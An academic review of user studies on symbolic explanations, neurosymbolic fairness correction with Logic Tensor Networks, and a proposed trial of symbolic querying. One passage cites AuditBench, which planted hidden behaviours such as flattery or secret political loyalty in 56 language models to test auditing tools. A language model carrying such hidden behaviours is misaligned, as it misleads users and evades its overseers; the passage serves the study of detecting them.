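Muggleton and colleagues also looked at what makes a program easier to understand. They gave four programs about family relations to 78 students who had some experience of Prolog. The main symbol was always called p, but some versions used familiar names such as "father" and "mother" for other symbols, while others used meaningless ones such as "q1" and "q2". Familiar names made the programs easier to understand.

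Students who worked out what p meant also answered more questions correctly. For the grandparent program, they averaged 6.56 out of 7, compared with 5.04 for students who gave a wrong name. For "ancestor", a rule that refers to itself, the averages were 5.75 and 3.08, and 32 of the 78 students named it correctly. Recognising the concept may have helped them answer, or students who read Prolog well may have done better at both naming and answering.

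A familiar name lets readers use what they already know, which helps if the rule agrees with that knowledge. The experiments on Z suggest that relying on that knowledge causes errors when the rule disagrees with it. A nurse who reads "fever" in a rule may apply the rule more quickly but be slower to notice that the symbol responds to one ward.

Adding a symbol for "parent" didn't help in general, although Muggleton and colleagues expected it to because it makes programs shorter. The great-grandparent program, for example, goes from eight rules to three. The only sign of a benefit was weak (p = 0.09), and it appeared for the great-grandparent program with meaningless names, among students who answered the questions before naming the concept. A shorter program leaves less to read, but the reader has to work out what the new symbol means.

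### When an explanation makes people worse

In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) call an explanation beneficial if people perform better after receiving it than after learning on their own, and harmful if they perform worse.

Ai and colleagues had a program learn a winning strategy for noughts and crosses, then turned its rules into English text with pictures of the board. In the first three trials, with university students, German middle-school pupils and online workers, the explanations had no consistent effect. They think the adults already knew the game too well to improve much and that the explanations overwhelmed the children.

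They then disguised noughts and crosses as the Island Game, in which players win by taking all three territories on an island or three territories with the same resource. The possible wins are the same, but most people don't recognise this. Participants chose moves in 15 positions, practised on nine, and then chose moves in 15 new ones. Everyone learned which practice moves were right, and half also received explanations.

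Ninety online workers took part. The main analysis covered 58 of them whose scores before the practice were close to the average, 29 with explanations and 29 without. The effect depended on how many moves ahead they had to plan:

- *Win in one move.* Explanations made no significant difference. The rule is to make the move that wins.
- *Win in two moves.* People with explanations did better (p = 0.028). The rule is to make a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent with none. A pair is two of your pieces in a line whose third place is empty, so your opponent can block only one of them.
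- *Win in three moves.* People did worse after the explanations (p = 0.005). The rule is to make exactly one pair, which your opponent has to block, so that you can then win in two moves from the new position.

A person who remembers only half of the three-move rule might make a pair too early and waste it. Someone without the explanation would rely on her own judgement, which may be better than an incomplete rule.

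#### The cognitive window

Ai and colleagues explain these results with a *cognitive window*, which has two limits. The first is on how much a person can learn. They treat learning as a search through possible programs and estimate how many programs people can search:

B = mⁿ · p^((1 + j)n)

Here m is the number of templates for a rule, p the number of basic symbols, j the largest number of conditions in a rule, and n the number of rules people can take in. In this game m = 4, p = 2 and j = 2, so the formula becomes 32ⁿ. Two rules give about a thousand possible programs, and four give about a million. The three-move strategy has seven rules, which give about 34 billion.

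The second limit is on how much work it takes to apply the explanation. Ai and colleagues measure this work by counting the symbols or marks that a person has to keep track of at each step, then adding up the counts. A board counts as 10, for nine squares and the word "board". To find one legal move, a person has to keep track of the question (12), the answer (21) and the fact that the search succeeded (1), for a total of 34. An explanation can help only if its total is lower than the total for solving the problem from the basic rules of the game. Counting pairs meets this condition for a two-move win, because it replaces a search through the opponent's replies. For a one-move win, the explanation takes as much work as solving the problem directly.

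The window is plausible, but the experiment gives little support for its exact limits. Ai and colleagues estimated n from participants' written descriptions of their strategies, getting two rules for online workers and four for students, and then used these estimates to explain results from the same experiment. A proper test would set the limits first and then predict which new explanations will help. They also count the lack of a significant effect for one-move wins as confirmation of the second limit, although an experiment with 29 people per group could easily miss a small benefit.

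The evidence for harm is somewhat stronger than the evidence for benefit. Correcting for the three kinds of position tested would require a p-value below about 0.017, which the harm at three moves would meet but the benefit at two moves would not. A separate group of 13 students was too small to settle whether explanations help or harm, since only nine had suitable starting scores and only two of those were in the group without explanations.

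People could also use a strategy they couldn't state. Another sample of 30 online workers described their reasons for particular moves. For two-move wins, only 2 of 37 descriptions from people who had explanations met the researchers' standard for a good answer, compared with 1 of 33 from people who did not. A test based on written descriptions would therefore have missed much of what participants could do.

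*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), a later paper from the same line of research, used explanations written by language models. Its subtitle states the conclusion that they "do not yet suffice" for teaching people an active learning strategy.

### Leaving out what doesn't matter

Simplifying an explanation can bring it within people's limits. Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026), in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, compared two ways to simplify. *Removal* deletes a condition, and *clustering* merges several conditions into one.

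In their example, a program classifies a flower as scented if it has spiky leaves, a head larger than its leaves, and a habitat that shows it needs water. Water and mud both count. If every flower in the collection has spiky leaves, removal deletes that condition because it never changes the result. Clustering replaces "water" and "mud" with "water or mud". A simplification is acceptable if, for every case in the collection, the simplified program returns the simplified version of the original program's result.

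This guarantee covers only the cases in the collection. If someone later finds a flower with smooth leaves that meets the other two conditions, the original program won't classify it as scented, but a reader of the simplified explanation would expect a scent. The simplified explanation is easier to use because it leaves out a condition, but that condition may matter for later cases.

Saribatur and colleagues tested both methods with online participants. For each of three imaginary classification problems, about flowers, mushrooms and cacti, participants studied two positive examples with explanations and then classified six new cases without explanations. One group saw the full explanations, another saw clustered ones, a third saw ones with details removed, and a fourth saw ones with both changes. The paper reports 99 participants, but the group sizes add up to 97.

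| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Higher with clustering than with full explanations, with or without removal |
| Answer time | Shorter with both changes than with full explanations or clustering alone |
| Confidence | No significant difference |
| Rated usefulness | No difference |

Here, accuracy measures understanding, and answer time is a proxy for mental effort. Clustering improved accuracy but had no significant effect on speed, while adding removal to clustering made people faster. Saribatur and colleagues conclude that removal reduces effort, but they report no significant advantage in speed for removal alone. The removal-only group had just 15 people, so a real effect may have gone undetected. Answer time is also an imperfect measure of effort, since people answer faster when they think less carefully.

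The improvement in accuracy is uncertain too. The overall test barely reached significance (p = 0.049). Accuracy was higher with clustering alone than with the full explanation (p = 0.009), and also higher with both changes together (p = 0.016). But four groups allow six pairwise comparisons, and a standard correction for that many would require a p-value below about 0.008, which neither result meets. Every group also received some form of explanation, so the experiment can't show how much any form helped compared with having none.

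Participants classified 82% of the positive cases correctly but only 70% of the negative ones. Saribatur and colleagues link this to earlier findings that negative cases are harder when a rule joins several conditions with "and". Participants had also studied only positive examples. The people who approved unsafe specifications were likewise less reliable when the right answer was no.

#### Tables, trees and lists

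A rule's layout can matter as well as its content. Muggleton and colleagues summarise several experiments that compared formats. Huysmans and colleagues (2011) found that people were more accurate, faster and more confident with decision tables than with other formats, including trees and written rules. In a survey by Allahyari and Lavesson (2011), people rated trees as more understandable than rules.

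Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016) compared two ways of organising rules. In a decision *list*, each rule applies only if all the earlier ones have failed, so a reader has to check the first four rules before using the fifth. In a decision *set*, each rule applies independently. People answered questions about decision sets faster and more accurately than questions about lists, and were three times as accurate with sets when they described the resulting classes in their own words. This suggests that the number of rules a person has to combine may matter more in a symbolic explanation than the total number shown.

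### Comparing the experiments

| Study | Participants | What they did | Main result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siu and colleagues | 62 adults, 13 familiar with formal methods | Judged whether a specification guarantees a win | 45% correct, with a strong bias towards approval | Abstract game; few experts |
| Hurley and colleagues | 55 adults, 43 in the main analysis | Did a similar task, with or without drawing routes | 65% correct; no significant benefit from drawing | Small groups; one session |
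| Muggleton and colleagues, chemistry test | 43 students who knew Prolog | Applied learned rules to new cases | 4.33 to 5.24 of 7 with rules, 1.76 without | Trained readers; rules correct by design |
| Ai and colleagues, Island Game | 58 online workers in the main analysis | Chose moves after explanations or practice alone | Better at two-move wins, worse at three-move wins | No consistent effect in three earlier trials |
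| Saribatur and colleagues | 97 or 99 online participants | Classified new cases from memory | Clustering raised accuracy; adding removal saved time | Uneven groups; nobody without an explanation |

The percentages and scores measure different tasks, so a higher number doesn't mean a better explanation.

Symbols helped people apply a correct rule to one case at a time, but helped much less when people had to decide what a set of rules guarantees in every case. Symbolic querying involves both tasks. A user who reads that striped horse-like animals are zebras can probably predict the network's output for a picture of a striped horse, if she can read the formula and the network follows it. Deciding whether a set of formulas rules out every unacceptable output is more like the task in the robot experiments.

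An explanation also helps only if people learn something from it that they couldn't easily work out for themselves. Only one student in 22 found the chemistry rule from examples, so students had a lot to gain from reading it. Adults who already played noughts and crosses well had little to learn from explanations of it, and people can recognise a move that wins at once without being given a rule.

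Length matters mainly because it adds to what a reader has to keep in mind. The two-move rule gave players a useful idea, the pair, so they didn't have to plan ahead. The three-move rule added more steps than they could remember. Clustering shortened what people had to learn but kept the distinction they needed. By contrast, an extra symbol for "parent" made programs shorter but rarely helped, and translating STL into English removed the unfamiliar notation but didn't make the judgement easier.

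None of these participants saw a truth value between 0 and 1, or a rule that matched a network only most of the time. Lakkaraju and Bastani's law students did read rules that only approximated a classifier, and many trusted a classifier they would have rejected if they had seen it directly.

The best-supported result is that people find it hard to judge what temporal-logic specifications guarantee. Two experiments with more than 100 people found this, although both came from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and used similar games. The first experiment and earlier work on Z also support the finding that people are biased towards approval, but the second experiment didn't find this bias. Learned rules had a large benefit in the chemistry test, but the evidence comes from one small group of trained students. The harm from the three-move explanation and the benefits of clustering each rest on a single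 experiment. Ute Schmid co-wrote all three papers that report benefits from learned or simplified rules, so replications by other groups would be particularly valuable.

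## Whether explanations help people correct a system

The participants in these experiments could read rules but not change them. Wagner and Garcez want users to correct the network as well. Their main evidence that this works comes from fairness experiments that involved no users.

### The loop and its conditions

Wagner and d'Avila Garcez set out the loop as an algorithm in *Neural-Symbolic Integration for Fairness in AI* (2021). The user queries a trained network. If a query's truth value falls below a user-chosen threshold, the algorithm adds the query to a list of new constraints. The user can also inspect the network with another explanation method and write constraints against anything undesirable. The network then trains again from its current weights on both the old and new constraints, and the cycle repeats until the user stops it.

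Suppose a loan officer wants to correct a network that treats women unfairly. She will get the result she intends only if something holds at every step:

| Step | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Query | The symbols mean what she thinks they mean, and the truth value reflects the applicants she cares about |
| Judgement | She can tell whether the answer reveals a fault |
| New constraint | The formula excludes what she objects to and nothing she wants to keep |
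| Retraining | The network changes its decisions and not the meaning of its symbols, and the change carries over to new applicants |

The algorithm as printed turns every query with a low truth value into a constraint, with no step for judging whether the query states how the network ought to behave. If the officer only wants to know whether the network predicts default for everyone in one postcode, a truth value of 0.1 is a good result. The algorithm would still add the formula and train the network to predict default for the whole postcode.

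### The fairness experiments

Wagner and d'Avila Garcez used two measures of fairness, both of which compare how often two groups get a positive prediction. *Demographic parity* is the difference between the two rates, which should be 0. *Disparate impact* is the disadvantaged group's rate divided by the other group's, which should be 1, though 0.8 or more is acceptable under a common industry rule. The two measures can give conflicting results when positive predictions are rare. If a bank approves 1% of women and 2% of men for a special loan, the difference is only one percentage point, but the ratio is 0.5.

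The first experiment simulated credit applicants, 5,000 of each sex according to Wagner's doctoral thesis, *Reasoning About What Has Been Learned* (2022). Each applicant had a true quality, calculated from four hidden factors such as income stability. The network saw only observable features, such as reported income and late payments, and the simulation under-reported errors for women. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez then calculated Shapley explanations with a tool called SHAP. They compared each feature's average contribution for women and men to find how much of the gap between the sexes came through that feature.

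To close the gap, they sorted each sex into five classes by true quality and added one rule per class:

∀x ∈ Fᵢ, y ∈ Mᵢ: D(x) ↔ D(y)

Here Fᵢ and Mᵢ are the women and men in class i, D means "defaults", and ↔ means "if and only if". After retraining, the gap fell from 0.64 to less than 0.001. The paper calls this figure "Disparity Impact", but it must be the difference in the SHAP chart rather than the ratio defined above, because a ratio of 0.001 would mean almost total inequality. The paper doesn't report accuracy for this experiment, which matters because a network that gave everyone the same output would also have no gap.

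The attributions revealed a gap and the features responsible for it, but they didn't determine the rule. The rule includes no features and would have been the same whichever feature was responsible. An analyst who traced the gap to late payments might have preferred to correct the payment records. The rule also depended on each applicant's true quality, which a real bank doesn't know. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez acknowledge that such an ideal measure of similarity can be impractical.

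The second experiment used three public datasets: Adult for predicting income, German for credit risk, and COMPAS for recidivism. The protected attribute was sex in the first two and race in the third. This time the researchers treated the bias as already known and measured it directly, without using attributions to find it. Because the data included no measure of true quality, they used the trained network to score everyone and divided each group into fifths by score. They then put the lowest-scoring fifth of the women in the same class as the lowest-scoring fifth of the men, and so on upwards.

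The network being corrected also determines who counts as similar. If it underrates women who have taken career breaks, they end up in too low a class, and the rule then requires the network to treat them like lower-scoring men.

Before the correction, the rules had truth values below 0.5. Disparate impact was 0.4 or less on all three datasets, and the difference in rates was at least 0.03. Afterwards, the networks met the thresholds for both measures. Their accuracy was on average 7.1% higher than that of the method in *FNNC* (Padala and Gujar, 2018), which includes the fairness measures in the training objective and increases the penalty for as long as the network misses the target. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez also compared accuracy with a fair version of naive Bayes, a simple statistical classifier, but its developers had measured fairness differently. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez took the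 rivals' results from the original papers instead of rerunning the methods, so differences in data preparation could account for part of the advantage.

A later team tried the same framework on the same datasets with a single parity rule. Greco, Alberici and colleagues (2023), in *Declarative Encoding of Fairness in Logic Tensor Networks*, give results for each dataset, before and after adding the rule:

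| Dataset | Accuracy | Disparate impact | Difference in rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 80.5% → 82.3% | 0.362 → 0.949 | 0.200 → 0.012 |
| COMPAS | 63.1% → 64.3% | 0.805 → 0.957 | 0.095 → 0.020 |
| German | 67.5% → 69.9% | 0.907 → 0.966 | 0.067 → 0.021 |

These figures support the claim that a logical rule can make a network's predictions much more equal across groups without lowering its accuracy. They also make the 2021 result harder to interpret, because the later study's uncorrected networks for COMPAS and German already satisfied the 80% rule, whereas Wagner and d'Avila Garcez's started at 0.4 or less. The teams may have prepared the data differently, and a network can exaggerate the bias in its data. But Greco and colleagues consider 0.8 too lenient a test on these datasets, and a network that merely passes it may not have needed correcting.

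### What averaging hides

Suppose Anna and Carl have nearly identical files, as do Beth and Dan, and all four are in the same risk class. The rule compares each woman with each man, which makes four pairs. Two networks each predict that two of the four people will default:

| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted to default | Anna and Carl | Anna and Dan |
| Default rate, women and men | 50% and 50% | 50% and 50% |
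| Truth value of the rule (p = 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Near-identical pairs treated alike | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

Both networks have perfect parity and give the rule the same truth value, but the second gives opposite predictions to every two people whose files match. *A neurosymbolic approach to AI alignment* says averaging makes the two groups "default equally on average". Both networks already do that when the rule's truth value is 0.5. To reach 1, a network would have to give everyone in the class the same prediction regardless of any real differences between them, which is far more than parity requires.

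A high average can also hide unequal treatment of one person. If a class contains ten women and ten men, and the network predicts default for only one woman, the predictions match in 90 of the 100 woman-man pairs. The truth value is 0.9, although the network treats her differently from every man in her class.

Wagner and d'Avila Garcez used p = 5 on the real datasets, which should put more weight on the pairs that differ. With the error-based mean described earlier, both networks in the four-person example would then score 0.13. But the formula printed in the 2021 paper raises the truth values, not the errors, to the power p. This gives more weight to the pairs that match, and both networks would score 0.87. The printed formula is probably a mistake, because the paper also states that the mean approaches the minimum as p grows, which is true only of the error-based version.

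A low truth value also does not prove unfairness. The usual way to calculate "if and only if" is to multiply the truth values of the two implications. With the operators in the 2021 paper, two people who both have an output of 0.5 get a truth value of 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.56, despite identical treatment. Truth values below 0.5 may therefore partly reflect an uncertain network, and training on the rule rewards confident outputs as well as equal ones.

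Treating similar individuals alike requires a different kind of check. In *FETA*, Mohammadi, Sivaraman and Farnadi (2022) warn that turning a fairness notion into a constraint doesn't always produce fair predictions. Their tool searches for counterexamples and feeds them back into training. It can also correct outputs at prediction time, which gives a guarantee for every possible input, not only the training data. In *A neurosymbolic approach to counterfactual fairness*, Heilmann, Manganini and colleagues add constraints for that notion of fairness to Logic Tensor Networks. They describe neurosymbolic research on the subject as still at an early stage.

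### From fairness to alignment

*A neurosymbolic approach to AI alignment* presents the fairness results as evidence for a method of aligning AI with human values. A reviewer for the journal asked what fairness and explanation have in common and whether they are all that matters for value alignment. The reviewer thought the step from these two to alignment was big and "insufficiently argued".

Wagner replied that the revised discussion defined the relationship thoroughly, and that the mechanism that makes a network fairer can also explain and revise any model through its concepts. He listed changes to the text but no new experiment. The journal accepted the revision, with Luc De Raedt as the responsible editor. Wagner and Garcez seem to have accepted much of the criticism, since they concede in the published conclusion that fairness and explanation don't guarantee value alignment.

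The review also changed the sentence about relevance. The first submission of *A neurosymbolic approach to AI alignment* said first-order logic might not fully capture every interaction, and so called it an approximation, "albeit a computationally relevant one". The same reviewer asked whether the paper needed first-order logic at that point. The published version calls it simply "relevant" and omits the reason for calling it an approximation.

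The fairness results support alignment only in the weakest sense, that a model satisfies a stated constraint. "Woman" and "man" have the same meaning for people and in the network because those labels come from the data, but "similar risk" may not, because the network's own scores define it. As for intention, the published article links the improvement to "the decision-making expectations of domain experts", but the 2021 paper describes no experts. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez chose the measures and wrote the rules themselves.

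### When people make the corrections

The best-known evidence that explanations help people correct a system comes from a model much simpler than a neurosymbolic one. In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) tested 77 people with a naive Bayes classifier that sorted messages by topic. One group saw which words had led to each prediction and could add words, remove them or change their importance. The other group could only tell the classifier the right topic for a message. The first group's method, called explanatory debugging, raised participants' understanding of the classifier by 52% and let them correct its mistakes up to twice as efficiently.

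This experiment tested both understanding and correction, which few studies do. But the first group had better controls as well as explanations, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The result also may not carry over to formulas. In a naive Bayes classifier, each word has its own weight, so a user who lowers the weight of "goal" can foresee the effect. Adding a formula to a neural network starts a round of training that may alter every weight in it. The user also has to write the formula, and even people who know temporal logic make many mistakes when they translate English into it.

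Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2021) came closer to Wagner and Garcez's proposal in *Right for the Right Concept*. They trained a neurosymbolic model on artificial scenes that deliberately contained a misleading pattern. In one class, for instance, the large cube was always grey in the training pictures but could be any colour in the test pictures. The model's explanations, which described objects and their properties, showed that it relied on the colour. Feedback that colour was irrelevant to this class then improved its results on the test pictures.

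The researchers simulated this feedback. They had planted the coincidence themselves, so they already knew the fault and how to correct it. The experiment is good evidence that a model can use correct feedback about concepts, but it did not test whether a user would notice the grey cubes, recognise them as a fault and state the right correction.

Real people are also less certain than simulated ones. Collins, Barker and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, studied models that let a person correct a concept, such as a bird's wing colour, before the model makes its final prediction. They object that earlier work treated people as always certain and correct. They had people label bird photographs with how sure they were, such as 70% sure of a colour, and used these labels as corrections. Training a model on uncertain labels helped it handle uncertain corrections.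 However, the people in this study only labelled pictures and didn't have to find out what was wrong with a model.

Logic Tensor Networks partly address uncertainty because a user can give each formula a weight. Greco and colleagues used such a weight to trade fairness against accuracy. A user could also give a low weight to a rule she doubts, but she would have to guess what the weight should be.

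### What a higher truth value can hide

An experiment in Wagner's thesis shows that truth values can be a poor measure of progress. A network learned who was whose ancestor among 17 people, using 22 facts about parents and a few rules. After the first round, the overall truth value was 1, but only 43% of the pairs that the network classed as ancestor and descendant were correct. There are 46 true pairs, so it had added about 62 false ones. Two rounds later, the truth value had fallen to 0.91, while the share of correct pairs had risen to 84%.

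Querying helped to find the fault. Wagner tested two rules with negative conclusions, about who is *not* a parent or an ancestor. Both scored only about 0.37, which showed that the network was predicting too many relationships, so he added more negative rules. The loop worked as intended here, for a user who already knew the family tree.

#### A wrongly written rule

One of the negative rules in the thesis is this:

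∀x,y,z: (¬parent(x,y) ∧ parent(y,z)) → ¬ancestor(x,z)

In words, the rule is that if x isn't a parent of y, and y is a parent of z, then x isn't an ancestor of z. This fails for Juliet, whose parents in the data are Joe and Janice. Janice isn't Joe's parent, so the rule implies that she isn't Juliet's ancestor. A rule like this can still improve the results, because most pairs of people aren't ancestor and descendant, so almost any rule that lowers the ancestor values will remove errors. But it can also remove correct answers. The network found all 46 true pairs at first and had lost about four of them by the third round.

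Greco and colleagues' parity rule has a subtler problem. It reads:

(∀x: privileged(x) → C(x)) ↔ (∀x: unprivileged(x) → C(x))

C stands for a positive prediction, such as approving a loan. In ordinary logic, the formula is true as soon as the network refuses at least one person in each group, however unequal the rates are. Averaging doesn't fully fix this if each "for all" covers everybody. Suppose 80 men and 20 women apply, and the network refuses ten of each. Each half of the formula then fails for 10 of the 100 applicants and scores 0.9, so the whole formula scores 1 with the operators that Greco and colleagues recommend. But the network has approved 87.5% of the men and 50% of the women, a disparate impact of 0.57. The networks that Greco and colleagues trained came much closer to parity, so their software may restrict each half to its own group.

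Authors can catch such mistakes before training by testing a formula on a few small cases and writing down the verdict they want for each. Juliet's family is enough to show the mistake in the first rule, and a list of 100 applicants is enough for the second. Some of the cases should be ones the formula ought to reject, since people who only look for good examples tend to approve bad specifications.

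#### Damage to other behaviour

Even a correctly written rule can reduce accuracy. In the Adult data, the share of high earners is 20 percentage points lower among women than among men, so a network that predicted every income correctly would violate parity. To satisfy parity, it would have to misclassify 20% of the women, 20% of the men, or some of each. Padala and Gujar found that accuracy fell more on datasets that were more biased to begin with. But Greco and colleagues found that accuracy rose slightly, and they suggest that the rule kept the network from overfitting, or fitting the quirks of its training data.

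Overall accuracy can stay the same while the errors move from one group to another. A rule about sex might shift mistakes onto older applicants, and neither the truth value nor the two fairness measures would show it. To detect this, the loan officer could run the old and new networks on the same applicants from outside the training data and list every decision that changed. If she wanted to help women whom the old network had underrated, most of the changes should concern them. Many changed decisions about other people would be a sign of damage.

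#### A changed symbol

Retraining can also make a rule true by changing what its symbols respond to, as might have happened with the black-and-white probe in the quagga example. The simplest version of this can't happen in the fairness experiments, because sex and race are fixed entries in the data. Greco and colleagues used this fact when they chose the Gödel implication, because training with it raises the truth value of the rule's conclusion and never changes that of its condition.

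The risk classes are less reliable because they come from the network's scores. If the software recalculates them after each round, a woman can move to another class, and the rule may hold for the new classes but not for the old ones. The officer can check this by keeping the original classes and calculating the rule's truth value for them too.

To check a concept probe, she needs labelled pictures that were not used in the retraining. If the probe recognised 95% of the black-and-white animals before the correction and 60% afterwards, the symbol has changed. She could also train a new probe on the original examples, using the corrected network's activations. If the new probe separates the examples well but the old one doesn't, the network still encodes the concept, but the old probe no longer detects it correctly.

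## What a convincing study would look like

A convincing study would give real users a trained network, let them correct it, and check whether their corrections work. Wagner and Garcez tested retraining but did not involve users. Siu and colleagues did test readers, though their study had no network to correct.

### Claims that could fail

"Symbolic querying improves human alignment with AI systems" is too vague to fail, because "alignment" can mean satisfying a constraint, sharing the meaning of a symbol, or doing what a person intends. It becomes testable as three claims about people who can query a network in logic, compared with people who can't:

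1. They predict its outputs on new cases more accurately.
2. They recognise more of its planted faults, without rejecting more sound networks.
3. When they correct it, the retrained network more often does what they wanted on cases that it didn't see in training.

Each claim is about what a person does with the explanation. *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* criticizes evaluation for becoming a test of explanations against every criterion that doesn't depend on a task.

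Researchers should also say in advance how large a benefit has to be to matter. Ten percentage points, or one more right answer in ten, is a reasonable threshold for a tool that takes an hour to learn. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) provides a template for reporting the result that covers the population, the task, the size of the effect, the comparison and the period. These details make clear that the result is not a claim about all users and all networks. A successful result might read: "Among nurses who triaged written notes, access to symbolic querying raised correct predictions by 12 points (95% confidence interval 5 to 19) compared with a plain-language explanation, over two sessions."

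The following trial is a proposal for testing the three claims. No one has run it.

### Networks with known faults

The networks use short notes about hospital patients to identify urgent cases. Each network first assigns values to the symbols fever, confusion and chest pain, and a rule then marks a patient as urgent if any of the three is present. The researchers write the notes themselves, so they know which symptoms each patient has. They also tell participants that the hospital wants to reuse the fever symbol to send feverish patients to an isolation room.

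The researchers plant one of three faults:

- *Ward.* The network marks every note from one ward as urgent.
- *Subgroup.* The network misses chest pain in women under 50.
- *Reasoning shortcut.* The fever symbol also responds to confusion. Either condition makes a patient urgent, so the urgency decisions are right, but the isolation rule would isolate confused patients who have no fever.

To produce the shortcut, the researchers train Logic Tensor Networks without labels for fever or confusion and keep the runs in which the fever symbol takes on the wrong meaning.

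They make eighteen networks, nine sound and nine faulty, with three versions of each fault. Each participant works with six networks, three sound ones and one with each fault, and knows only that some are sound.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) have already planted faults on this scale in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 language models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and gave an AI investigator different tools for finding them. The results depended heavily on how the behaviour was planted. Tools that helped with models trained on documents describing a behaviour often made the investigator worse at auditing harder targets. The hospital trial should therefore plant each fault in more than one way, for example by changing the training labels in one version and the mix of patients in another.

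### Five groups

Software assigns participants at random to one of five groups. Everyone sees the same twenty notes with the network's urgency decisions, has the same amount of time, and uses the same screen layout.

| Group | What participants also get | What a comparison with free querying tests |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | Nothing | Whether querying helps at all |
| Placebo | Query software that gives facts about the notes but not the network, such as how many mention a fever | Whether the answers help, or only the activity of asking |
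| Non-symbolic explanation | Ten facts about the network in plain sentences, such as "It marked 196 of 200 notes from Ward 7 as urgent" | Whether querying in logic beats a plain explanation |
| Fixed rules | The same ten facts as formulas | Whether choosing one's own questions helps |
| Free querying | The ten formulas, plus software that evaluates any formula on the whole collection or on a single note | – |

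Comparing the plain sentences with the fixed rules isolates the effect of symbolic form, because both contain the same information. A program chooses the ten facts by a procedure the researchers set in advance, because a person who knew the faults might include the one fact that reveals a fault.

The trial needs both a placebo and a group with no explanation, as an experiment by Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, shows. They asked 189 people to choose the best age for claiming a US state pension in a series of invented cases. After each practice case, one group read a real explanation ("This person has a long lifespan, so they should file later"), one read a placebo that restated known facts, and one read nothing. In a later test without explanations, the average errors were:

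| Group | Average error |
|---|---|
| Real explanations | 2.52 years |
| No explanations | 2.87 years |
| Placebo | 3.05 years |

The real explanations significantly reduced the error compared with the placebo, but not compared with no explanation. But they significantly raised the bonuses people earned for accuracy in both comparisons. If the placebo group had been the only comparison, the benefit would have looked larger than it was. People who read placebos were about as satisfied with the AI agent as those who read real explanations, within half a point on a seven-point scale.

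A static placebo wouldn't be a fair comparison for querying, because querying keeps people busy. *The As-If Machine* (2026) dealt with a similar problem when it tested whether writing a personal story with an AI makes policy risks feel closer. Its placebo group used the same software to write an unrelated story, such as one about meeting a celebrity.

The plain-language group matters because doing better than no explanation is a weak test. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) describes an experiment on matching research papers to suitable reviewers. Highlighting similar passages in the paper and the reviewer's profile helped people more than explanations of the model did, even though the highlights contained no information about the model.

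### What each participant does

The trial takes three hours, split into two sessions.

1. *Baseline.* Before assignment, participants take short tests of logic and medical knowledge, report their experience with AI, and predict the outputs of a practice network.
2. *Intention.* Also before assignment, they read 40 notes and mark which patients they would want the system to treat as urgent and which they would want it to isolate. The software locks these answers and hides 20 of the notes for the rest of the trial.
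3. *Prediction.* They spend ten minutes with each network and then predict its urgency decisions for eight new notes, with their confidence in each prediction. Explanations stay on the screen, but nobody can run the test notes through the network.
4. *Fault finding.* They say whether each network is fit for both jobs and, if not, mark the notes that show the problem.
5. *Correction.* They correct the network or leave it alone. All groups have the same tools, a menu for building an if-then rule and the option to relabel notes. The researchers then retrain the network.
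6. *Reliance.* In the second session, participants judge 40 more patients themselves, then see a network's decision and can change their answer.

The score for a correction is the share of the retrained network's decisions on the 20 hidden notes that match what the participant asked for in step 2. A careless correction to a sound network lowers the score, as it should. Participants can revise their intentions after seeing a network's decisions, because some will have good reasons to, but the main analysis uses their original answers. Otherwise, participants could change their intentions to match whatever the network already did.

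Giving everyone the same correction tools avoids a weakness of the explanatory debugging experiment, in which the group with explanations also had better tools. But the trial then tests whether querying helps people decide what to correct, not whether logic is a good language for writing corrections.

In *Explainability in Focus*, a report on a 2025 research seminar, Stumpf, Teso and Daly make the same basic recommendation. To show that explanations help people improve a model, researchers should compare corrections made with and without explanations, because the corrections alone could produce a before-and-after improvement. For a study with 20 images, they suggest that the model make about three mistakes, since more could quickly destroy participants' trust. At that rate, 40 decisions would include six wrong ones. Reliance on wrong outputs is then the share of these six in which a participant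 who was right at first switches to the network's answer.

The software also logs every query. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced good evidence about a hidden behaviour when tested alone but didn't help the investigator that used them. They attribute this to the investigator using the tool too little, failing to tell useful output from noise, or failing to turn the evidence into a correct hypothesis. If people don't benefit from querying, the logs would help to separate these causes.

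### Who takes part

The trial recruits nurses, who would use such a system at work, and people trained in formal logic, who can read the formulas without help. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* advises against testing an explanation of loan decisions only on computer science students, because bank customers don't share that background. A trial with only logicians would have the same problem, but if the nurses don't benefit, the logicians' results could show whether the notation is the reason.

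Within each occupation, the software balances the groups by AI experience and education. Siu and colleagues found that education was a significant factor in how well people judged specifications.

### How many people

The usual formula for comparing the averages of two groups is

n = 2 (1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / d²

where n is the number of people in each group, σ the standard deviation of their scores, and d the difference the researchers want to detect. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided 5% level, which means that a useless tool would produce a significant difference in 5% of trials. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which means that a real difference of size d would produce a significant result in 80% of trials.

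Siu and colleagues' participants had a standard deviation of 20 points. A 10-point difference then requires 2 × 7.84 × 400 / 100, or about 63 people per group. Halving the difference quadruples the number:

| Aim | People per group |
|---|---|
| Detect a 10-point difference | 63 |
| Detect a 5-point difference | 251 |
| Detect a 10-point difference on each of three outcomes | 84 |
| Detect a 10-point difference at a 0.5% level | 107 |
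| Show that two equally good groups differ by less than 5 points | 274 |

#### Several outcomes

With three independent outcomes tested at the 5% level, a useless tool has a 14% chance of producing at least one significant result. The simplest adjustment is to test each outcome at a third of that level, 1.67%, which raises the number of participants per group from 63 to 84. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends choosing a single primary outcome. A smaller trial should choose correction as its outcome, since it comes closest to what people mean by alignment. This trial keeps all three because any one of the claims can fail while the others hold.

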